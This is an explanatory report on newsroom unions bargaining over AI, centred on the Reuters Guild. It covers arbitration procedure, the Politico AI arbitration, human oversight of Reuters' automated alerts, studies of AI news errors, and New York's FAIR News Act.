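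1. The reporter or the union has 15 business days to file a written grievance that identifies the clause and the remedy they want. Managers meet them within 10 business days and reply within another 10.
2. If the company rejects the grievance, the union has 10 business days to request a second meeting. The two sides hold it within 15 business days, and the company has 10 more to reply.
3. The union then has 15 business days to demand arbitration and another 15 to start choosing an arbitrator. The two sides have a further 15 to agree on one or take turns striking names from a list of five.

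If everyone used all the time allowed, an arbitrator could schedule a hearing only after 115 business days, or more than five months.

An arbitrator's decision is final and binding, and courts rarely overturn it. In August 2026 an arbitrator ordered The Washington Post to reinstate Karen Attiah, an opinion writer, with full back pay and lost benefits (Williams, 2026, *Washington Post ordered to reinstate Black opinion writer*).

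An arbitrator can only apply the contract, so the outcome depends heavily on its wording. In 2025 the transport company Transdev won a case over a clause that required 10 days' notice of bulletins about new policies or procedures. The company had created a supervisor's job without giving notice, and the arbitrator ruled that a job was neither a policy nor a procedure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Arbitration/Job Posting (Arb.)* (2025). A publisher could similarly argue that an update to its existing software is not "new AI technology".

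### When an employer must bargain over technology

Labor law also gives a union some say over technology without an AI clause. How much depends on whether the subject is mandatory or permissive. Employers and unions must bargain over mandatory subjects, which are wages, hours and other conditions of employment. Permissive subjects are other lawful matters, such as which products a company sells. Either side may raise a permissive subject, but since *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958) neither may hold up a contract over it. A union that struck to win a permissive demand would break the law, and the strikers could lose their legal protection. The Reuters Guild therefore needs its AI demands to count as mandatory subjects, or at least to avoid striking over any that do not.

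The law also distinguishes a business decision from its effects on employees. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its work at a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners but not over the decision to stop. If Reuters introduced a program that drafts stories about company results, decision bargaining would cover whether to use it, and effects bargaining would cover matters such as retraining, workloads and severance. A union has a much weaker position in effects bargaining because management has already decided on the change.

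The court expressly left automation open in that case, and there is still no binding answer on whether an employer must bargain over a decision to replace work with AI. The union argues, in NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*, that using AI to do its members' work is a mandatory subject of bargaining. *Fibreboard*, the 1964 ruling on replacing maintenance staff with a contractor's employees, supports this if a publisher simply has software do the same work more cheaply. The publisher could answer that buying software, unlike hiring another company's workers, is an investment decision.

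News organizations can also argue that they shouldn't have to bargain over some rules about what they publish, because those rules are partly editorial. In *Peerless Publications* (1987), a case about a Pennsylvania newspaper's ethics code, the labor board accepted that a newspaper may sometimes adopt rules without bargaining if they are narrow and meant to protect its credibility. Reuters might make the same argument for a rule on checking AI output. The argument would not cover using AI to set pay or choose whom to lay off, and it would be weak for AI monitoring, since the board held in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden workplace cameras.

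A union can give up its right to bargain even over a mandatory subject by agreeing to a management-rights clause, which lists matters the employer may decide alone. Politico's clause lets it change "technologies", though its editorial-rights clause makes new technology subject to the contract's AI rules. In Endurance Environmental Solutions (December 2024), the labor board ruled that an employer may act alone only where the union has clearly and unmistakably waived its right to bargain, as OnLabor (2024) reported. Previously, the employer only had to show that the contract's wording covered the change. A general right to change "operational methods" would probably have covered an AI tool under the old standard, but may not under the current one.

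The NLRB may overturn the current standard. In August 2026 its general counsel, Crystal Carey, included management-rights waivers in a list of precedents to challenge, according to CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026). The board now has the three Republican votes it would need to overturn the standard. The existing precedent applies until the board acts, as the employers' law firm Jackson Lewis notes.

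Because the Reuters contract has expired, the Guild may have more legal say over a new AI tool today than it would under a new contract with a broad management-rights clause and no AI rules. A waiver of bargaining rights in a management-rights clause generally lapses with the contract, while the duty to bargain over mandatory subjects continues.

An AI clause would help a union even if the NLRB decided that the clause covered a permissive subject of bargaining, not a mandatory one. In a 2026 case brought by Dallas–Fort Worth musicians, the NLRB found no violation when an employer changed contract rules on electing a players' committee, because that subject was not mandatory. A union with such a clause can no longer count on the NLRB to defend it, but can still take the employer to arbitration for breaking the contract.

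### The Politico arbitration

In November 2025, Politico's journalists won one of the first major American arbitration cases over AI in a newsroom. Their contract allows Politico to adopt new AI technology, but the company must give 60 days' notice if the technology will "materially and substantively" affect union members' duties. If the union asks, the company must bargain over the effects during those 60 days, but it can then go ahead without an agreement. The contract also requires any AI that assists with newsgathering to comply with Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

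Live Summaries, one of the two products in the case, produced AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate for Politico's homepage. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and misattributed political actions, according to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025). The PEN Guild, the union unit at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, said the company quietly removed the errors instead of publishing corrections.

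The second product, Report Builder, let subscribers to the expensive Politico Pro service generate policy reports from the journalists' work. Staff asked it what two groups they had invented, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. Tani (2025) reported in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* that the tool described the weavers' concerns about data privacy and the plumbers' support for a bill on taxing tips. An error in a report on Indiana was more worrying because it concerned a real event. The report described the overturning of Roe v. Wade, a ruling Politico had broken the news of in 2022, as something that might still happen. Politico's product team later corrected the error.

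Management said that Report Builder was a test version, closer to a search engine than to a replacement for journalists, and that subscribers had asked for it. At the hearing in July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz conceded that some of its output did not reflect reality and that he would not publish it as an article. But he argued that the newsroom's standards did not apply because the tool was "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering staff had built it and no editors reviewed its reports (Roush, 2025, *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*).

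The comparison with a search engine holds only in part. Nobody expects an editor to check every page of search results, but a search engine mainly points readers to existing articles, while Report Builder wrote new text under Politico's name. Accepting the "outside the newsroom" argument would also have made the oversight clause almost worthless, because the company could have avoided human review by leaving editors out of the project.

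The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had launched both products without the required notice or bargaining. Politico had displayed the summaries prominently without human editing and left errors uncorrected. Report Builder had produced 500-word reports, with headlines and citations to journalists' work, without editorial review. The arbitrator wrote that AI wins if the goal is speed, but that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* quotes another passage that calls some of the reports' material "erroneous and even absurd".

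Those remarks attracted the most attention, but the finding on notice would have been the same even if the summaries had been perfect. The finding on oversight was harder to reach because the clause covers AI used in newsgathering, with collecting, organizing, recording and maintaining information as examples. Politico could have argued that a finished summary is publishing, not newsgathering. The union did not explain in its announcement how the arbitrator dealt with this wording. A clause covering all AI-generated content, like the one the Reuters Guild is seeking, would weaken that argument.

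Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would keep their commitments under the contract. They also wrote that the company must adapt quickly and did not plan on "being left behind" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*).

The two sides then spent months negotiating the remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and never to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The notice clause alone would not have guaranteed this, because Politico could have given 60 days' notice, bargained and relaunched both tools. The oversight clause probably helped the union more in these talks, because having an editor check every report would have removed much of the appeal of an instant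 service. Politico can still introduce other AI products if it follows the contract.

The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The union filed its first grievance in August 2024, the month of the convention. The ruling came 15 months after that filing, and the shutdown about 21 months after it. By the shutdown, Report Builder had been available to subscribers for more than a year. A publisher that wanted an AI product for a single election could break such a clause and face the consequences long after the vote. A right to an expedited hearing, or a requirement to suspend a disputed tool until the ruling, would address this problem better than a longer notice period.

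The decision binds only Politico, though the union calls it an important precedent. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive but can disagree. Politico's staff also have to defend the result soon, because their contract allows arbitration only during its term, which ends on 31 January 2027.

### ProPublica and The New York Times

At ProPublica, the union tried to get AI rules into its first contract after more than two years of talks. In March 2026 the newsroom published its own AI principles. Management said it had sent them to the union's bargaining committee beforehand and received "no meaningful edits". Mark Olalde, a member of that committee, said the union had no chance to bargain over or change them, and objected that they did not mention job protections. On 6 April the union filed a labor board charge over the policy, and two days later its members struck for a day (Poynter, 2026).

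Both accounts could be true. An employer that shows the union a draft is consulting it, and can reject every suggestion. Bargaining requires a genuine attempt to reach agreement, and the rule against changing working conditions during talks also applies when the two sides are negotiating a first contract. ProPublica could have replied that principles about editorial standards did not change anyone's working conditions.

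Olalde wanted members to be able to refuse an AI tool without punishment if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow their work or break ProPublica's ethical guidelines. A spokesperson said it was too soon to know how AI would affect the work, and that ProPublica would not "make promises we can't responsibly keep". That objection is stronger against a promise about staffing in four years' time than against a right to refuse a faulty tool, because granting that right does not require management to predict anything.

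The four-year contract that members ratified in July requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy. The policy must commit to transparency and to human involvement in implementing AI tools, and a new committee gives union members a say on technology, according to NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition*. Management can no longer abolish the policy or drop those two commitments, but it seems to keep control of the details. The union's list of contract highlights does not include the right to refuse a tool.

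In May 2026 the union for The New York Times's technology staff filed two grievances, one over the use of AI programs to monitor members' performance and the other over a failure to notify the union. In the NewsGuild of New York's announcement, *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), Benjamin Harnett, who chairs the unit's AI committee, compared the monitoring to setting an arbitrary story quota for journalists. The announcement does not include a response from the Times or describe what the programs measure.

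The union also filed a labor board charge, saying that the Times had failed to answer three requests since March for information about its use of AI. That charge may matter as much as the grievances, because employees can see an AI-written article but may have no way to tell that software is scoring their work. An employer must generally give a union the information it needs to enforce a contract, so a clause on monitoring would both limit what managers do and strengthen the union's claim to information about it.

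### What the contracts contain

NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss said in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that between 85 and 90 of the union's contracts had explicit AI provisions in July 2026. In April, he had put the number at more than 70 since the environmental news site Grist agreed to one in 2023, according to TheWrap's *AI Arrives at the Newsroom Bargaining Table*. AI clauses have become common, but the count includes both weak and strong ones. The table gives an example of each main type.

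| Type of clause | Example | What management can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and bargaining | Politico must give 60 days' notice of major new tools | Introduce the tool once the period ends |
| Limits on use | At The New Republic, generative AI may complement editorial work but not be the primary tool for creating it | Provide AI for supporting tasks |
| Job protection | Ziff Davis may not lay off union members because of generative AI or use it to cut their base pay | Lay people off for other reasons |
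| Labels and bylines | CBS News 24/7 staff may withhold their bylines from AI-produced work | Publish the work without the byline |
| Joint committee | A Times committee on generative AI meets twice a year if the technology staff's union asks | Make the decision itself after a discussion |

Many contracts combine several of these. Ziff Davis must also label any AI-generated content conspicuously, have a person with editing duties review it, and give a joint committee advance notice of new tools. Other contracts require training, which matters if an employer can discipline someone for misusing AI. Some provide extra severance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The Times journalists are seeking a share of licensing revenue.

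McClatchy's newspapers show how a union contract can limit a company's use of AI. The company uses an AI tool to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. Kathy Vetter, its chief of staff for local news, said the company would put reporters' bylines on the results wherever a union contract did not prohibit this, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. At The Sacramento Bee, which ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026, reporters are withholding their bylines, but they have not stopped the company from using the tool on their reporting.

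### The case for leaving AI to policy

Publishers argue that AI changes too quickly for a contract that lasts three or four years. Danielle Rhoades Ha, a Times spokesperson, told the Columbia Journalism Review that the newspaper favors safeguards but wants "flexibility to iterate as the technology evolves". Before ProPublica reached its settlement, Tyson Evans, its chief product and brand officer, said it was too soon to know where the tools would end up.

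The Ziff Davis contract shows how a definition of AI can become outdated. It excludes from generative AI "any existing technologies" that assist writing, such as spell-check and grammar checks. When the two sides agreed on this definition in 2024, they presumably had in mind software that corrects punctuation. A grammar checker can now rewrite a whole article, and the company could argue that the exclusion still covers it. An outdated definition can also hurt the employer if it forces editors to label harmless corrections as AI-generated content.

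Publishers can also object to letting an outsider decide whether their products meet editorial standards. An arbitrator may know little about journalism or software, and the arbitrator's decision is nearly impossible to appeal. These risks are a reason to write the clause precisely, though a precise clause is more likely to become outdated.

A contract can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating responsibilities and procedures instead of particular technologies. A requirement that an editor approve a story before publication applies no matter what software drafted it. Politico's notice clause lets the company adopt tools that nobody had imagined in 2024, after a 60-day wait. That wait could hurt the company if a competitor launches first, but the company could shorten it by reaching an agreement with the union sooner. Employers and newsroom unions dealt with this problem before, when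 they negotiated over the introduction of computers in the 1980s and 1990s.

A joint committee can handle some changes between contracts, such as whether a new transcription tool needs training. It works best when the two sides already trust each other. Politico's general labor-management committee can discuss technology, but it cannot amend the contract, and the union cannot file a grievance over what happens there. A committee without a right to information or advance notice may learn about a tool only after its members have started using it.

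A reopener clause requires the two sides to bargain again over one subject before the contract expires. Reuters and the Guild could sign a three-year contract and agree to renegotiate the AI rules after 18 months, leaving pay and everything else in place. This would answer the objection that nobody can write AI rules for three years. But the union would have little leverage to improve the rules if the no-strike clause still applied during those talks. Without that clause, Reuters could face another strike threat halfway through the contract and lose much of the labor peace it expects in return for raises. Sending unresolved AI proposals to an arbitrator would avoid that risk, but management would have to let an outsider write the rules as well as enforce them.

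## Human oversight of AI-generated news

Human oversight means requiring a person to check AI-generated content. Reuters' editors say publicly that they insist on it, while the union says management has rejected its proposal for such a requirement. Both statements can be true, because a contract clause could easily go further than the company's current practice. Reuters has published some financial news without a human check since the 1990s, and its AI principles leave room for it to publish more this way.

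### Where Reuters uses AI

An alert is a one-line headline that financial customers receive before a story is available. Reuters publishes about 100,000 business alerts a month, according to *From lab to newsroom* (Gupta, 2025). When a company issues a press release, a tool called Fact Genie scans it in under five seconds and suggests alerts. Journalists check the suggestions and decide which to publish. Reuters' software highlights the relevant passages of the release to speed up the check, according to Reuters' *AI and the Future of News*. The goal is to publish the most important alerts within 30 seconds of receiving a release, and the first often goes out within six seconds.

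Customers pay to get news seconds earlier. In a Nieman Lab article that Roush (2026) quotes, Erik Bucy and Milad Jalalian Ebrahimi write that a 30-second delay in reporting a central bank decision could cost traders significant sums.

Reuters follows an alert with an "urgent", a story of up to three paragraphs. Editor-in-chief Alessandra Galloni said in March 2026 that Fact Genie now helps write some urgents too, according to *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’* (Tobitt, 2026). In a July lecture excerpted in *How Reuters is using AI to help its reporting* (Roush, 2026), Galloni said Reuters could draft the first paragraph of a breaking story in under a minute and have half a dozen translations moments later.

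Many journalists encounter AI in Leon, the program they write stories in. It suggests headlines, drafts bullet-point summaries and looks for errors, according to Langer (2026). Digiday reports that another tool can combine a press release and an interview transcript into a first draft. Reuters' chief technology officer, Mahesh Ramachandran, writes in *The tools that keep Reuters journalists* that the summary tool has raised the share of major stories with bullet points from 33% to 94%. More than 100 translators use the program CheckMATE to improve machine translations in seven languages. AI voices narrate some video packages in Spanish and Portuguese, but Galloni says Reuters does not generate any pictures or video with AI.

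Reuters also sells AI-assisted products. Super Summaries, short reports on company earnings, began in July 2025 and have added more than 3,600 companies to the agency's earnings coverage. A video tool for customers recognizes faces, transcribes and translates, and carries a disclaimer that AI did the work, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2024).

Some uses need much less checking. Andy Sullivan, a politics editor, built a bot that reads about 200 regulatory filings three times a day and sends 25 to 30 colleagues a morning digest. If the bot misreads a filing, a reporter wastes an hour but no customer sees the mistake. The bigger risk is that it misses a filing, which a person who checks only the digest would not notice.

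Other agencies set different limits on AI. PA Media, the main British domestic agency, uses it for transcription and for searching large datasets but does not put AI-generated text on its wire. Its editor-in-chief, Jack Lefley, called this a red line. A similar ban would cost Reuters far more, because much of its business is turning company announcements into headlines for traders, while PA sells mainly to publishers and broadcasters.

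### What Reuters promises about review

Galloni and ethics editor Alix Freedman set out four principles in a memo to staff, which Roush (2023), in *What Reuters is telling its journalists about using artificial intelligence*, printed in full:

- Reuters regards AI as a chance to improve its journalism.
- Reporters and editors will be "fully involved in – and responsible for – greenlighting" anything that relies on AI.
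- Reuters will disclose the use of an AI tool where it is material to the result.
- Exploring the new tools is "not optional", but journalists must stay skeptical and verify.

As an exception to the second principle, Reuters may publish a story in "an entirely autonomous fashion" if its journalists have determined that the technology meets its standards. In that case, people approve the tool once rather than each story. The memo does not specify which journalists decide, so the decision could be made by senior editors, who are journalists but are outside the bargaining unit.

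The exception describes an old practice. Reuters developed its first fully automated alerts in the 1990s. By 2023 it was publishing more than 1,000 pieces of economic data a month without human intervention and had been sending automatic alerts on company results for about 15 years. Such software mostly copies a number from a known place in a document into a fixed sentence. It can fail if the document's layout changes, but it does not invent quotations.

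Reuters' promises about its newer tools are firmer. Galloni said in March that Reuters does not send out AI-drafted urgents "until a human is looking at that and making sure that it's correct". Ramachandran writes that the summary and translation tools do not produce content that goes straight to readers. The London Stock Exchange Group promises customers in *Reuters Super Summaries* that Reuters journalists and editors oversee every Super Summaries item before publication. "Oversee" could mean checking each summary against the company's results, or watching a queue of summaries and stopping any that look odd.

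All of this is company policy, which management can change. The 2023 memo, which was explicitly preliminary, said Reuters would not publish AI-generated stories until the tools were accurate and reliable enough. Three years later, AI was drafting the openings of some stories. This is consistent with the memo because the tools have improved, but the company judged for itself when they were good enough. Langer says Reuters has a framework for future autonomous publishing. In its *Data and AI ethics principles*, the parent company, Thomson Reuters, commits only to "strive to maintain meaningful human involvement".

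### What the two sides disagree about

The NewsGuild has described this disagreement publicly in only one sentence, which says that management rejected the journalists' proposal for "adequate human oversight" of AI-generated content. Neither side has published its proposal, and Reuters has not commented on the claim. Management may have refused any oversight clause, or it may have offered a weaker one that the union considered inadequate, so the union's sentence does not show that Reuters rejects human oversight.

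Gruenberg goes further, writing that Reuters refuses to mandate human oversight and correction and that the union wants people to check all AI data. This may accurately describe the proposal, but it could equally be a loose paraphrase of the union's sentence.

One possible explanation is that Reuters accepts the practice but refuses to put it in a contract. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that management at The New York Times has similarly resisted, in its own contract talks, a clause on human oversight that the paper's policy already contains.

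At Reuters, the two sides could also disagree about substance, and the clause's definition of AI may matter more than the word "oversight". If the Guild's clause covers everything software publishes, Reuters would have to start checking economic data it has published automatically for decades. If it covers only generative AI, the company's public statements already come close to what the union wants, and management would mainly be giving up the option of removing the check later.

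### What an oversight clause has to specify

A clause that said only "AI-generated content must have human oversight" would leave most of the practical questions to an arbitrator.

| Question | What Reuters has said | What a clause would need to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Which content? | People approve AI-assisted work, but Reuters may clear a tool to publish alone | Whether older automation is exempt, and who clears new tools |
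| When? | Before publication for AI-drafted alerts, urgents and Super Summaries | Whether a later check is ever enough |
| Who checks? | "A human", or "journalists and editors" | Whether the person must belong to the unit |
| With what power? | Journalists decide which suggested alerts to publish | Whether they can also suspend a faulty tool |
| In how much time? | A 30-second goal for key alerts | Whether a journalist may miss the goal without a penalty |
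| Under whose name? | The named journalist is responsible | Whether that journalist may refuse the byline |

The first version of New York's FAIR News Act, which the State Senate printed in July 2025, included a clause of this kind. It required a human worker to review AI-generated news before publication, with authority to "approve, deny, or modify" it. The clause specified when the review happens and what power the reviewer has, but not how long the reviewer gets or who it should be.

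The choice of reviewer affects jobs as well as accuracy. An experienced editor in Bangalore, Reuters' largest newsroom, could check American earnings alerts well, as could a manager in New York. Either would satisfy a clause that required "a human", but the work would move out of the bargaining unit. If the Guild insists on one of its own members, Reuters can fairly object that union membership does not make a check more accurate. The union's best answer is that its contract protects members, but not managers, who refuse to publish something.

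Time may be the hardest part of human oversight. If Fact Genie takes almost five seconds to scan a release and the first alert goes out within six, the journalist has little more than a second to check it. That is enough to compare one number with a highlighted passage, but not to read the release. Under the official goal of 30 seconds, the journalist would have about 25. Reuters could double or triple the time for checking and still meet that goal, though a competitor might publish first.

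Volume is less of a problem. Gupta reports that 250 to 300 journalists produce the 100,000 monthly alerts, which works out to fewer than 20 per person per working day. But company results arrive in clusters, often just before the market opens or just after it closes, so a journalist may have nothing to check for an hour and then a dozen releases at once.

Arlyn Gajilan, who oversees AI governance at Reuters, told a conference that the company did not want disclosure rules that seemed to change who was accountable. The journalist whose name is on a story is responsible for it, whatever tools produced it. This rule discourages people from blaming the software, but it also makes reporters answerable for faults in tools that management chose. Alerts, the fastest AI-assisted product, normally carry no byline, so the rule does not identify who is responsible for them.

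### How often AI gets news wrong

In July 2026 Galloni said there was "abundant evidence" that AI-generated content lacks the accuracy users need, according to radioinfo's *The further news travels from a human reporter*. Some of the best-known evidence is an October 2025 study by the EBU and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that State of Digital Publishing also cites. About 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, and 31% had serious sourcing problems.

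The study tested consumer assistants in mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Those assistants also answered open questions from whatever they found on the web, whereas Fact Genie has the much easier task of working from a single document that a journalist can open. The study is therefore weak evidence of how often Reuters alerts are wrong. It is more relevant to how other companies' chatbots retell Reuters stories.

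Bloomberg is a closer comparison to Reuters. The New York Times reported in March 2025 that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen AI-written article summaries so far that year. Bloomberg replied that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards. Its head of editorial standards, Laura Zelenko, has told the Columbia Journalism Review that it publishes nothing without human oversight, so such oversight evidently does not stop every error. Three dozen corrections may be few for a company that publishes thousands of stories a day, but if 1% of Reuters' alerts fell short, that would be 1,000 a month.

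Reuters has not published its own error rates, but it seems to have them. Jonathan Leff, the former contract negotiator who now oversees newsroom AI, told Langer that the company tracks its main tools by speed, errors and coverage. The union could ask for the error figures in bargaining, and they would be better evidence than any outside study. A very low rate would support Reuters' case for flexibility.

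Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran a detection program on about 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It classified about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated, with higher rates at small local papers. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Detection programs make mistakes, and the study did not measure whether the articles were accurate or whether an editor had read them. Still, the findings suggest that readers can't rely on publishers to disclose AI use, and that staff may not know about it either unless a contract gives them a right to ask.

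### How well people catch the errors

The value of human review depends on how likely the reviewer is to notice a mistake. *From guidelines to architecture*, published by the Reuters Institute (an Oxford University research center separate from the newsroom), describes three experiments in which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested this with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning questions and could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong.

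The second experiment added time pressure, and the third paid people for correct answers and told them how they were doing. The effect persisted in both, so telling newsroom staff to be careful may not solve the problem.

The participants, however, were solving puzzles and had no source document to compare with the answer. Reuters journalists have one, and they check facts professionally. The effect is probably not the same size for them, but they may well still tend to accept a fluent answer, especially at the end of a long shift.

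Better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. If one Reuters alert in 1,000 is wrong, a journalist who checks 17 a day will encounter an error about once every three months.

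Reuters researchers built a tool to write synopses for legal editors and expected it to save everyone time. Junior editors did work faster, but senior editors took longer because they analyzed the AI's choices and reread the original text, Gupta reports. Gupta does not say whether the senior editors caught more mistakes. If they did, part of the time that AI saves comes from checking less.

An oversight clause should therefore cover working conditions as well as the check itself. Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted material its staff must review, after finding that close checking tired them. Reuters could also put deliberate errors in practice material and measure how many its editors catch, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. The results would help both sides decide how many seconds a check needs. The union would want a promise that managers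 would not use the scores in performance ratings.

### Four cases

#### An automated earnings alert

When a company publishes its quarterly results, a person who confirms every revenue and profit figure adds delay and catches few errors, because those figures appear in standard tables. The software could instead publish figures close to what analysts expected and hold surprising ones for a journalist to check. Journalists would then review the figures where a mistake is most likely to move prices.

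The wording of the release is harder to check. If the company raises its sales forecast but cuts its profit forecast, the tool might suggest an alert about sales alone. The alert would be accurate, and a journalist who looked only at the highlighted passage would approve it. Galloni says the tools have "real trouble prioritising" and lack news judgment, which this check requires. A sensible rule would let software publish figures from tables on its own but require a journalist to choose among alerts drawn from text.

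A last-second human check can fail badly. In September 2008 a six-year-old story about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced online without its original date. An employee of an investment newsletter posted a summary to Bloomberg terminals, and the airline's shares lost about three-quarters of their value within minutes. They recovered most of the loss that day, but people who had sold at the bottom did not get their money back. For a news agency, correcting an alert 10 minutes later is therefore a poor substitute for getting it right.

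#### A machine-translated story

Reuters planned in 2023 to label some stories "translated and published by machine", while its CheckMATE users edit translations before publication. Both approaches can be reasonable. A customer may prefer an instant, clearly labeled translation of a routine market report to a better one an hour later. The risk is greater in a story that accuses someone of a crime, where mistranslating "charged" as "convicted" could be libelous.

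American reporters usually can't check a translation of their story. In Spanish, *billón* means a million million, so a bad translation of "$5 billion" could multiply the sum by 1,000 under the byline of a reporter who doesn't read Spanish. Translators abroad are better placed to catch such errors, but they are not in the Guild's unit. Giving reporters the right to remove their bylines from unchecked translations would protect them better here than the right to review the translations.

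#### A chatbot that answers from the archive

A chatbot writes each answer when the customer asks, so nobody can review it beforehand. A clause that required review before publication would in effect ban the product. At Politico, an arbitrator found that a similar tool broke the contract partly because editors did not review its reports. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) allows newsrooms to publish chatbot answers without prior review if they build in safeguards, use verified material and monitor the tool regularly.

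Monitoring can work if the sample is large enough. If 1% of answers contain a serious error, an editor who reads 100 random answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and an editor who reads 300 has a 95% chance. The editor would then need the authority to take the chatbot offline. But editors would find a problem this way only after some customers had received wrong answers. Answers drawn from an archive can also be outdated, because a story that was correct in 2019 may name a chief executive who has since left.

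#### A customer's AI summary

An AI summary of an accurate Reuters story can put false information under Reuters' name. In December 2024, Apple's software summarized BBC alerts on iPhones and displayed the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The BBC had not reported this. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps the following month. Gruenberg gives a milder example, an AI summary that wrongly identified Senator Angus King as a candidate in the 2026 Maine election.

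The Guild's contract cannot bind Apple or any other customer. Reuters could require customers to label AI summaries, link to the original and correct errors quickly, and the union could ask Reuters to include those terms in its customer agreements. Large technology companies might refuse. An oversight clause would help least with errors in customers' AI summaries, although those errors may reach the most readers.

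### The New York FAIR News Act

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, by 53 to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026). The bill applies to any news content available in the state that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". Publishers must put a conspicuous label at the top of such content, or read one aloud at the start of audio. The attorney general can ask a court to stop violations and impose penalties of $1,000 for the first violation and $5,000 for each later one, under the final text in the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025).

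The bill no longer requires anyone to check anything. Besides human review, its first version would have:

- made employers tell staff when and how they used generative AI to create content;
- barred employers from training AI on journalists' work without consent and a chance to bargain over payment;
- barred them from using AI to displace staff or take over their duties;
- required safeguards for confidential sources.

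A revised version of the bill from the New York State Senate kept only the labeling requirement, and the final version added the penalties. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York (2026), which had lobbied for the bill, called it "an important first step". Even if the bill becomes law, the Reuters Guild will have to secure human review through contract negotiations.

Content eligible for copyright registration needs no label. American copyright protects only what a person contributed, so a story would probably be exempt if a journalist had substantially rewritten it, but not if the journalist had approved it without changes. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) points out that publishers would have to answer an unsettled legal question for each item. A one-line alert is probably too short for copyright, so an AI-written alert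 might need a label even if someone had checked it carefully.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption gives publishers a reason to review such text, but it also tempts them to count a quick glance as a review.

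Reuters might not find the New York rule very burdensome. Jane Barrett, its head of AI strategy, has promised to tell readers if AI did something "primarily or solely", which is close to the bill's standard. Its customers could have more trouble. The New York State Broadcasters Association warns that a station could be liable for AI content from an outside news supplier even if the station did not know that AI had created it. Reuters would probably have to mark such items in its feeds so that New York radio stations knew when to read out the warning.

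Press-freedom groups object on constitutional grounds. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the bill would make news organizations adopt the government's preferred message, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026). Publishers also fear that a label will discredit accurate stories. In a Gallup survey cited in Straight Arrow's *New York wants cigarette-style labels on AI-generated fake news*, more than a third of respondents said a label would reduce their trust, and 7% said it would increase it.

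NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss answers that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. That is true, but a union contract could solve this problem without raising the constitutional one, because a publisher that signs a contract has agreed to its terms. Rottman also sees a role for collective bargaining and does not want the state to interfere with it.

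Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the FAIR News Act and does not seem to have done either. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reports that on 20 November Hochul, citing possible constitutional problems, vetoed a different bill that would have made AI platforms warn users that AI output may be inaccurate. The FAIR News Act is open to a similar objection and affects the press directly, so a veto is a real possibility. If Hochul signs it on the last day, the labels will become compulsory on 1 March 2027.

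## Compensation for jobs eliminated by AI

AI displacement pay is money that an employer owes employees whose jobs it eliminates because of AI. It comes on top of the severance that many contracts promise after any layoff. If the contract included such pay, Reuters could still replace a copy editor with software, but it would owe the editor more than in an ordinary layoff.

Several other protections are easy to confuse with displacement pay. The table shows what each would do for that copy editor.

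| Protection | What the copy editor gets | Must someone show that AI is the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary severance | Pay after any layoff, usually more for longer service | No |
| AI displacement pay | Extra pay after a layoff | Yes |
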